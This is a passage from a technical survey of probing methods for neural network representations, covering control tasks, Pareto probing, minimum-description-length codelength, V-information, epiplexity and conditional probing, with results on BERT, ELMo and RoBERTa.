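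*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection to control tasks. It tested a probe that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, yet other tests in the paper indicated that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that accuracy on the random labels depends only on the probe. This accuracy fell when the language model's weights were random, which shows that the hidden states had contributed to it.

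The maximum-information view has an awkward consequence if BERT is injective, as Pimentel and colleagues assume. BERT's hidden states then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so better probes give better estimates of a quantity that doesn't depend on BERT.

They tried to rescue something by comparing BERT with a baseline. A control function, c, takes a hidden state and replaces it with a vector for the word alone, without its context. The gain is the information that this throws away:

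gain = I(h; Y) − I(c(h); Y).

The gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. With perfect probes, it equals the information that the rest of the sentence gives about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself gives. That amount depends on the language, such as English or Basque, and would be the same for any network that kept sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and said that a perfect probe gives insight into language, not into the network.

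Imperfect probes distorted the estimates. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the best validation loss. The baseline was fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. On parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five of eleven languages, and the largest was 0.27 bits, in Korean. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. Sampling error aside, the BERT probe must have fallen short of the best possible prediction by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did. On the labels of grammatical relations, BERT beat fastText in every language, but by at most 0.55 bits, in English.

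BERT's hidden states contain all the information that a word's identity does, so the Turkish result must be due to how hard that information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that a network might make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any. They urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously and mentioned V-information as a possible attempt. They also warned against using a probe's number of layers in place of such a definition, since an MLP with one hidden layer can represent a vast range of functions if that layer is wide enough.

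### Bigger decoders without a plateau

A researcher following this advice would enlarge the probe until its score stopped improving, then treat the final score as close to the total. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested whether scores level off in convolutional networks, image models whose layers apply the same filters to one small patch at a time. For each layer, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output and scored it by R², the fraction of the patch's variance that it recovered on new images.

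Their main decoder was linear. To see how much its limits mattered, they added nonlinear hidden layers of increasing width and tested the resulting decoders on 20 layers from five networks. They tested each layer with its trained weights, with random weights, and with weights trained for reconstruction, which made 60 cases. They had set two standards in advance. R² should change by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of the cases when the hidden layer's width increased from four to sixteen times the tested layer's number of output channels. A decoder trained on shuffled patches, which have no real connection to the tested layer's output, should score below 0.1 in at least 90% of the cases.

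Both checks failed. Only 63% of the cases had levelled off, and only 58% passed the test with shuffled patches. It isn't clear what the higher scores in the second test measure, because a decoder that has memorized random pairings should gain nothing from them on fresh images.

The first failure has a clearer pattern. All 21 cases in which the layer had more outputs than directions in which its input patches mainly varied had levelled off. Only 44% of the other 39 cases, in which the layer had to compress its input, had done so. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore treat recoverability for the compressing layers as a lower bound that rises with wider decoders.

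For those layers, the largest decoder's score could be just below the total or far below it, and the trend doesn't show which. A plateau wouldn't show that the score is close to the total either, since probes of every practical size would level off at about zero on an encrypted message. A powerful probe therefore measures V-information for a large V whose limits depend on the researcher's time and hardware.

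Comparisons between trained and random weights depended less on the choice of decoder than total scores did. In 18 of 20 layers, the linear decoder and the widest one gave the same result on whether trained weights preserved more of the input than random ones. The size of the difference typically changed by about 0.01, and never by more than 0.061. The task also differs considerably from those in the original dispute, because reconstructing an image patch is much harder for a decoder than naming a part of speech. On easy labels, scores can level off almost immediately as decoders become more powerful, as they did for parts of speech in ELMo.

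### What a low loss can come from

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's worry in Pimentel and colleagues' terms. A probe's expected log loss is the conditional entropy, H(Y) − I(h; Y), plus a KL divergence that is small when the probe has learned the task well. Since H(Y) is fixed, they argued, a low loss can come from either a hidden state that is rich in information or a probe that has learned the task well.

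This defence is only half successful. A KL divergence can't be negative, so if the hidden state holds no information about Y, the loss can't fall below H(Y) however good the probe is. A low loss on new data therefore always means that the information is there, as Pimentel and colleagues maintained. In an injective network, however, I(h; Y) is the same at every layer, so any difference in loss between two layers must come from the KL divergence, which Pimentel and colleagues treated as estimation error.

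Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent criteria for choosing a probe. If both use log loss, each has an error equal to the difference between two KL divergences, one for the real task and one for the control. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states. This is not true of Hewitt and Liang's tasks, where a word determines its label and a linear probe got 71.2% of the labels right. The conclusion can still hold, because hidden states that identify the word contain all the information about its control label, and that amount is the same for every probe.

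Their experimental support is weaker. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because the correlations between accuracy and log loss versions of the same criterion were just as low. A more cautious reading is that probe rankings depend heavily on the details of the score.

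### Reporting the whole trade-off

*Pareto Probing* starts from the observation that maximizing either accuracy or simplicity alone gives absurd results. Maximizing accuracy measures the information in the sentence, for the reason just given. Maximizing simplicity favours the crudest possible input. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues showed this with one-hot vectors, which identify each word and contain nothing else. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, which is exactly what one-hot vectors provide, so by this standard they encode grammar better than BERT does.

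"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" proposed training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. Suppose one probe reaches 90% accuracy with a complexity of 10, another 88% with 20, and a third 95% with 50. The second probe can be ignored because the first is both simpler and more accurate. The first and third are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other probe improves on them in one measure without being worse in the other. The set of such probes is the Pareto frontier for a hidden state. The paper compared hidden states by the area under this frontier up to a chosen maximum complexity, which it called the Pareto hypervolume.

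They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm. The rank is the number of independent directions the probe uses from the hidden state. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which reflects the overall size of the weights. For MLPs, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorize.

The part-of-speech results were odd, because fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every value of the nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Part of the reason was that the task was easy, since looking up each word's label in the training data was already 86% accurate in English. The paper then turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the grammatical tree of the whole sentence. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32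 for one-hot vectors. BERT had the advantage in four of the five languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

The frontier does not show how much complexity is acceptable. On English parts of speech, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was best for complex ones, so which of them encodes more grammar depends on how complex a probe is allowed. The hypervolume ranks them by combining all levels of complexity up to a maximum, but a different maximum could reverse the ranking. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advised against reporting the hypervolume without the curves.

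The method also doesn't settle what complexity is, which they called "a very open problem". A limit on rank rules out some functions, while a penalty on the nuclear norm only discourages them. The norm also depends on the units of the hidden state. If every activation were ten times larger, a probe with weights ten times smaller would make identical predictions with a tenth of the nuclear norm. This may have favoured the one-hot vectors, whose word vectors were trained along with the probe, because the penalty as written covers only the probe's weight matrix. Enlarging the word vectors and shrinking the weights to match would make the probe look simpler without changing its predictions.

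*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) requires a family of probes to stay the same when an invertible affine map transforms the hidden state, for example by rotating or rescaling it. The set of all linear readouts meets this requirement, but the set of linear readouts with capped weights doesn't. The requirement excludes some arbitrary choices of V, but the set of all functions also meets it, so it can't determine how powerful a probe should be unless something else limits the family's size.

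Current advice has not resolved the dispute. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks and using the least expressive probe that will do, unless more complexity is justified, but the dispute was about what would justify it. One response is to penalize complexity in the same units as the prediction errors, as codelength does. Another is to use the network's own components to determine what the probe may compute, as Alain and Bengio had done for the last layer.

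## Minimum description length: charging for the effort of reading

A probe's accuracy and complexity are hard to weigh against each other when they are measured in different units. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both in bits. They score a hidden state by codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed for the probe itself. The code is short only if the probe predicts the labels well and is also simple to describe or quick to learn.

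The approach rests on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to this principle, the best explanation for data comes from "the shortest description of that data" (Grünwald and Roos, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019).

### Alice, Bob and the missing probe

Alice and Bob have the same n hidden states, but only Alice has their labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels, she can ignore the hidden states and use the uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per label, or n log₂ K in total.

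If Alice and Bob already shared a trained probe p, she could give short codewords to the labels that p considers likely. By a standard result of Shannon's, the message would then take

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits,

plus at most one bit for the whole sequence. This is the probe's total log loss. But Bob can't have trained the probe, because training requires the labels that he is waiting for. Alice must therefore get the probe to him too, directly or indirectly, and the codelength includes what that costs.

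The expected length of any code they use is at least n times the conditional entropy H(Y | h), so the hidden states can save them at most n times the mutual information.

Alice and Bob must agree on more than an architecture, because a code corresponds to a single probability distribution and an architecture is a family of them (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, 2026). A universal code turns the family into one distribution, which encodes the data in nearly as few bits as the member that turns out to compress it best. Voita and Titov used two such codes.

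### The variational code

The most direct method is to send the probe's weights first and the labels second. At ordinary precision, the weights take too many bits for this to compress the labels. Voita and Titov's main probe had about 2.07 million weights, which take 66 million bits at 32 bits each, about 13 times the length of the uniform code for their entire dataset.

Most weights do not need 32 bits, because small changes to them hardly affect the predictions. The variational code takes advantage of this by replacing each weight with a probability distribution. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior, α, over the weights. Training then gives Alice a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the rest. The codelength is

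L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + average over θ drawn from β of [−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)].

The second term is the expected log loss on the labels. The first, the code length of the probe, comes from the bits-back argument. Alice uses random bits to draw a set of weights θ from β and sends the weights to Bob. If she rounds each of the m weights to a precision ε, sending them takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits, and drawing them uses −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) random bits. After Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find β and work out which random bits she used. Those bits could have carried another message, so Alice can subtract them from the code length. The precision ε cancels, leaving log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), whose average over β is the KL divergence.

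Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best value is 1. Specifying the weight to within about 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and specifying it to within 0.01 takes 6.6. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep its prior, which requires no bits. Training minimizes the total bits for the probe and the labels, so a weight becomes more precise only if that saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole units, so training also pruned the probe.

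### The online code and the learning curve

The online code, also called the prequential code, sends no weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its learning algorithm. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block and end up with identical weights. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has every label:

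L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states).

The sum runs over all blocks after the first, and θᵢ stands for the weights learned from the first i blocks. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each step, so they trained only ten probes to compute each codelength.

For example, if there are 1,000 binary labels, the first 100 take 1 bit each under a uniform code. A probe trained on those 100 might encode the next 100 at 0.5 bits each, one trained on the first 200 might encode the next 200 at 0.3 bits each, and one trained on the first 400 might encode the last 600 at 0.2 bits each. The total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 120 = 330 bits, about a third of the 1,000 bits the uniform code would need for all the labels.

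This total is closely related to the learning curve, which plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples it was trained on. If Alice and Bob retrained the probe after every label, each label would add the curve's height at that point, so the expected codelength would be the area under the curve. With longer blocks, they retrain only once per block, which replaces the curve with a step function.

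The learning curve also shows how many bits it takes to learn the probe. If the probe trained on all 1,000 labels has a loss of 0.15 bits per label, someone who already had it would need only 150 bits to encode the labels. The other 180 bits go toward learning the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the curve and the loss it finally reaches.

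One code measures the size of a probe and the other measures the data it needs, but both are supposed to estimate the same quantity. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the two can agree. Each hidden state is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1. Alice could send Bob the list of those positions, which takes d bits, and the labels would then need no more bits. Or they could use the online code and work out the positions by solving linear equations. Alice would then send 1 bit for each label that the earlier ones do not determine, and there are at most d such labels. With enough examples, the total is again d bits.

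To make trained networks look better than random baselines, some researchers had shrunk the probe and others had shrunk its training set. Voita and Titov saw both fixes as indirect ways of taking effort into account.

### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag. The training data had 950,028 labelled words. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, a setup that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 of ELMo gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, and layers 1 and 2 add context.

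| Layer | Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real tags | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real tags | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real tags | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the control labels differ by less than 6 percentage points, but the variational code for the control labels is more than five times as long. The code for the real tags takes about 0.09 bits per word, including the probe. Much of the difference comes from the size of the probe after pruning. Each probe began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Pruning left 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control labels. In total, the probe for the real tags kept about 40,000 weights and the probe for the control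 labels about 307,000.

At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control labels, but codelength is shorter for the real part-of-speech tags. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is wrong, but which measure is right depends on the question. Layer 0 determines a word's control label completely but not the part of speech of an ambiguous word, and the accuracies reflect this difference in information. Codelength is shorter for the real tags because they follow patterns that many words share, whereas a probe has to learn the random labels word by word. Like selectivity, codelength is therefore biased against properties that a probe has to learn item by item.

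Codelength was also steadier than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The layers' codelengths were well separated for all five seeds. Voita and Titov also tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task than for the real tags in eight of the ten, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all of them.

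They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, the variational code was 483 kilobits long using layer 0, 273 using layer 1 of the random network and 209 using layer 1 of the trained one. The trained network is clearly better, and the gap looks larger in code length than in accuracy (97.8% against 95.7%). But the random network saved 210 kilobits over layer 0, compared with 274 for the trained one. Most of the saving on this task therefore came from mixing in the neighbouring words, which takes no training.

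### What the researcher still chooses

Voita and Titov say their method needs no manual search for probe settings, but their results across ten settings only partly support this. For the real tags at layer 1, the variational code stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits. For the control labels, it ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits, and the online code ranged from 477 to 790. The size of the gap between real tags and control labels therefore depended on the settings, although the ranking stayed the same. All ten probes were also MLPs trained with the same optimizer, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a linear readout or a transformer.

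The variational code also requires a prior. Grünwald and Roos note that the user has to supply it in the Bayesian version of MDL, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls the choice "seemingly arbitrary". A prior centred on zero gives short codes to probes with small weights, while one centred on the network's own trained weights would favour a very different set of probes. The same paper proves that an asymptotically optimal family of variational codes exists for transformer encoders, which would make the choice of prior matter less in the long run. But a probing experiment has a fixed number of labels, so the differences between priors can still be large.

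The online code has no explicit prior, but the learning algorithm plays the same role, because how it learns from little data determines which answers the code favors from the start. In an example from Grünwald and Roos, a learner that has seen m₁ heads in m coin flips predicts heads with probability (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). The online code built from this rule is identical to a Bayesian code with a particular prior over the coin's bias.

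In textbook statistical models, these choices matter less as data accumulate. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, the source of Voita and Titov's two codes, cite the classical result for a model with k parameters. Under strong assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all have length

n H(Y | h) + (k/2) log₂ n,

up to a constant. Each parameter then costs about 10 bits when there are 950,028 labels, so Voita and Titov's probe alone should have cost about 20 million bits. The codes they measured were around 200 times shorter. Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and there is no general guarantee that the two codes will agree on them.

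The variational and online codes did not agree on images. Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which take 166 kilobits with the uniform code. The best variational code took 89.0 kilobits and the best online code 45.3. Voita and Titov suggested that the particular variational method might explain the gap, since their own two codes gave similar results. But their codes did not always agree either. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained ELMo than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

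In online coding, a large network can overfit the first few blocks so badly that it does worse than guessing, and that early loss stays in the total code length. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Switching between models as the data grow reduces the problem.

The size of the dataset matters most, because it determines how much accuracy a rule must add to justify its extra complexity. Suppose a more accurate rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. To make up for those bits, it has to save a thousandth of a bit per label if there are a million labels, but a whole bit per label if there are only a thousand.

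The parity example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Take d = 1,000 and compare the raw bits with another hidden state that holds the label but is wrong one time in ten. The noisy label requires 0.469 bits per label from the start. The raw bits require up to 1 bit per label until the learner has found the rule, and none afterwards. The noisy label therefore has the shorter code after 1,000 labels (469 bits against nearly 1,000) but the longer one after 10,000 (4,690 bits against 1,000).

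Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's task and Voita and Titov's probe. With 461 labels, the online code was shortest for layer 0, at 885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's code was much shorter than layer 0's, at about 52,600 nats against 92,400.

Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing a target loss, ε, and measuring only the area under the learning curve that lies above ε. This "surplus description length" stops growing once the probe reaches the target, however much data is added. With a target of 0.1 nats per label, layer 1 scored 2,765 and layer 2 scored 7,070. Layer 0 never reached the target, so the method gives only a lower bound of 40,883 for it. The method also requires someone to choose ε, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the learning algorithm still affects the result.

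### How this differs from V-information

V-information does not account for the effort of finding the right function. The reader can use any function in V, however hard it is to find, but none outside it. In the parity example, if V contains all the parity rules, the raw bits have 1 bit of V-information about the label and the noisy label has 0.531 bits. The raw bits score higher whether the reader has seen ten examples or ten million. If V contains only linear readouts, the raw bits have no V-information about the label when the rule involves two or more positions.

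Codelength replaces this sharp boundary with a gradual penalty. The probe can use any rule its architecture allows, but a complicated rule adds to the codelength, so it helps only if its predictions save more than it adds. This penalty matters less as the dataset grows. If the learning algorithm eventually finds the best function in V, the codelength per label approaches the conditional V-entropy, and the average saving per label over predictions without the hidden state approaches the V-information.

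Which measure is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. Codelength suits someone who plans to train a new classifier on a hidden state and has to pay for labels. It is harder to justify as a description of what the network itself can use, because the later layers are already trained. The probe is trained from scratch, so its codelength includes the extra bits needed to learn how the network arranges its hidden states.

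### MDL probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MDL probing, usually with the online code, which works with any standard probe. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applied it to models of word formation to measure how well they encode phonological features, the properties that distinguish speech sounds. Because the languages had datasets of different sizes, the study computed a compression score by dividing the length of the uniform code by the online codelength. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) used the online code to study how language models encode gender, but it divided the online codelength by the uniform codelength, so a score of 5 in the first study corresponds to 0.2 in the second.

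Such ratios can mislead when labels are unbalanced. If 90% of the binary labels are the same, a probe that ignores the hidden state can get a compression score of about 2.1. Comparing the codelength with the entropy of the labels avoids this problem.

The method has also been applied to more than hidden states. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether explanations that highlight the words most important to a model's answer reveal if the model used a supplied text or its own memory. For five models, including GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B, they trained a probe to predict the source from the highest importance scores and reported the online codelength per example. They also estimated mutual information, but added the codelength because the estimate doesn't penalize complexity and is prone to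 overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends. When the text contradicted the model's memory, two widely used kinds of highlight left about 91% of the uncertainty about the source unresolved.

### Epiplexity: structure without a chosen label

MDL probing measures how hard it is to learn one property that a researcher has picked. Finzi and colleagues apply the same principle to a whole dataset, X, and ask how much there is in it for an observer with limited computing time to learn. They consider every program P that can both generate data and calculate the probability of any given data within a time limit T. They then choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code:

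P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity, and H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy.

Epiplexity is the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program predicts them as well as possible. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

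Finzi and colleagues illustrate other combinations with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 quickly, so it had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, and its output looked entirely random. The loss on rule 54 kept falling slowly, which indicated a great deal of learnable structure. All three rules have very short programs that an observer with enough time could run exactly, so these differences exist only for an observer without enough time.

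This also means that epiplexity can fall when the time limit rises. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first grew with computation, as models learned more of the patterns in the rows. Beyond a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps one by one gave a shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Nobody can search all programs, so the practical estimates use neural networks. The simpler one is the area under the training loss curve above the final loss, the same quantity that gives a probe's description length in the online code. Finzi and colleagues call it a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not produce a bound, and because it does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. Their more rigorous alternative, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated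 by a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. It is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, though the two mostly rank datasets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal that a network could be trained on directly.

Epiplexity counts what the observer has to learn, and it also differs from V-information in how it treats computing time. Finzi and colleagues observe that a limit on V restricts the predictor but not the search for it, so the best function in V may be one that nobody could find in practice. Their estimates use a single computing-time budget for both training the network and using it.

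Epiplexity needs no label because the program has to predict the entire dataset. This makes it useful for comparing training data. With a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the most epiplexity of three datasets, followed by chess games and then small images, in which more than 99% of the information looked random. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves had more epiplexity than the same records in the usual order. Models trained on the reordered records were as good as those trained on the usual order at chess puzzles after further training, and better at judging who was ahead.

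Without a label, though, epiplexity does not show what the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures an amount and does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. They also define a conditional version, in which the program predicts Y from X. With hidden states as X and part-of-speech tags as Y, this is a form of MDL probing with a time limit in place of a probe architecture. The researcher must choose the time limit, and a program that runs within it may not resemble anything the network computes.

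## Conditional probing: what a layer adds to a baseline

RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, starts from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent each word without its context. A linear readout of these embeddings gets 90.8% of coarse part-of-speech tags right, and a linear readout four layers later gets 97.6%. Most of the later layer's score was already available before the network used any context, so researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a layer's score to estimate what the layer adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, argued that this subtraction can mislead. They proposed comparing a probe that receives only the baseline with one that receives both the baseline and the layer.

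### What a probe's log loss estimates

Conditional probing relies on the fact that an ordinary probe's test log loss estimates the conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | h), where V is the set of functions the probe's architecture can represent. Estimating this entropy requires approximating both the search for the best function in V and the average over the true distribution. Training the probe on log loss approximates the search, and measuring its loss on fresh examples approximates the average. Subtracting the test loss from H_V(Y) gives an estimate of the V-information, whereas the probe's accuracy estimates neither quantity.

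H_V(Y) is the same for every layer, so comparing layers requires only their losses. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses negative V-entropy in this way to track how usable information about the correct answer changes across the layers of several language models.

### Where subtraction goes wrong

Write B for the baseline. If the scores are log losses, subtraction estimates

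H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | h) = I_V(h → Y) − I_V(B → Y).

Suppose a label has eight equally likely values, so three bits specify it. The baseline holds the first two bits and the hidden state holds the third. A linear readout gets 2 bits of information from the baseline and 1 from the hidden state. Subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden state's gives −1 bit, even though the hidden state supplies the bit the baseline lacks. The same could happen with parts of speech. Few words are ambiguous, so a hidden state that encoded only the tags of ambiguous words would score worse than a plain word embedding.

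This problem does not arise for an observer with unlimited computation. Pimentel and colleagues defined their "gain" by subtraction and proved that it equals a conditional mutual information, I(h; Y | c(h)), where c(h) is the baseline. The proof works because c(h) is a function of the hidden state h, so an observer who has h and can compute c already has the baseline. A linear readout or a small MLP may be unable to compute c.

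Pimentel and colleagues' estimate for Turkish was negative, which is impossible for a gain in mutual information. It could be correct as a difference in V-information, because an MLP may be able to extract less information from BERT's hidden states than from fastText's vectors.

### Conditioning on the baseline

Hewitt and colleagues define conditional V-information as

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

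Conditional probing uses two probes, one trained on the baseline vector concatenated with the hidden state and the other on the baseline vector concatenated with zeros. The second probe's loss minus the first's estimates how much the hidden state adds to the baseline. The zeros keep the two inputs the same length, and any other constant would work. In the three-bit example, the first probe's loss can approach zero and the second's is 1 bit, so the hidden state adds 1 bit.

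Rearranging the definitions gives the exact relation between the two methods:

I_V(h → Y | B) = [I_V(h → Y) − I_V(B → Y)] + I_V(B → Y | h).

The last term is the information the baseline would add to the hidden state, which the layer has lost or made too hard to read. Unlike conditioning on the baseline, subtracting it counts this information against the layer.

Conditional probing requires an extension of Xu and colleagues' definition of V-information, which handles only one input, either present or blank. With several inputs, the number of conditions on the blanks grows exponentially. Hewitt and colleagues replaced each blank with a constant and generalized optional ignorance. For any function in V and any choice of inputs to hold fixed, V must also contain a function that makes the same predictions whatever values those inputs take. Linear readouts meet this requirement, but networks with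 a frozen first layer that mixes the inputs may not. When the requirement is met, conditional V-information is never negative.

The value can be positive even when the hidden state does not predict the property by itself. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, the baseline is the label plus random noise, and the hidden state is a copy of the noise. The hidden state alone carries no information about the label, but a linear readout of both vectors can recover the label exactly by subtracting the hidden state from the baseline.

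### Parts of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues used linear readouts as V and each network's context-free layer 0 as the baseline. They tested five properties of English text: coarse and fine parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and sentiment.

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first contextual layer beat its second on parts of speech only because word identity was easier to read from the first. On coarse parts of speech, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16 when the baseline's score was subtracted, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 when the probe was conditioned on the baseline. The first layer still led, but by about half as much. For grammatical relations, its lead shrank proportionally less, from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

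The difference between the methods is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. The table gives results in bits for coarse parts of speech. With the embedding alone, the loss was about 0.335 bits.

| Layer | Loss from layer alone | Loss from embedding and layer | Gain by subtraction | Gain by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
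| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The gain over the baseline falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only 3% when measured by conditioning. The embedding already supplied nearly all the information that became harder to read, while the information that came from context stayed readable through layer 12.

For grammatical relations, however, the gain fell over the same layers under both methods, by 0.119 bits with subtraction and 0.089 bits with conditioning, so some of the contextual information did become less accessible to a linear readout. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning barely changed the pattern.

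Very small differences in these results mean little. The measured loss on sentiment at layer 4 rose from 0.545 to 0.549 bits when the probe also received the embedding. Adding an input can't raise the best achievable loss, so this 0.004-bit rise is estimation error. The 0.001-bit difference between layers 4 and 8 in the table is well within that error.

### Gains without new information

A joint probe's advantage over a baseline probe does not prove that the hidden state contains information the baseline lacks. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, using vision transformers that classify images. Their probes predicted whether a classifier's answer was correct. One probe received the classifier's confidence padded with zeros, and the other received the confidence joined to "routing" signals, which describe how the image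 passed through the network.

When V is limited, a signal can improve on the baseline without adding new information. In one example, the baseline O is −1, 0 or 1, the added signal is O², and the chance of a correct answer depends only on O². Adding the signal improves a linear readout by about 0.037 bits, even though O² can be computed from O. Conditional V-information correctly counts this gain as usable information.

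Training can also produce a false gain. Liang and colleagues kept the real confidences and routing signals but drew new labels at random, using a formula that depended only on confidence. A linear readout could represent that formula exactly, so routing had nothing to add for either linear or MLP probes. The linear probes showed no gains in 600 comparisons, but the MLP probes showed 308 false gains.

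The cause was a common software setting that kept the version of each MLP with the best validation accuracy during training, while the researchers compared the probes by log loss. Versions that make the same yes-or-no predictions can have very different log losses, and the software tended to keep a poorly trained version of the baseline probe. In a controlled test on 120 comparisons, choosing versions by accuracy gave 50 false gains, while choosing by log loss from the same training runs gave none. In a second implementation, replacing the routing signals with random noise produced false gains just as readily.

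Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and adjusted training according to validation loss, so this fault probably doesn't affect their results. But even the corrected comparison can miss small signals. When Liang and colleagues planted a signal of about 0.007 bits, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 trials. A permutation test, which refits the probe after reassigning routing signals among examples with similar outputs, detected it in 21. A small or negative gain is therefore weak evidence that a layer adds nothing.

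### Floors and ceilings

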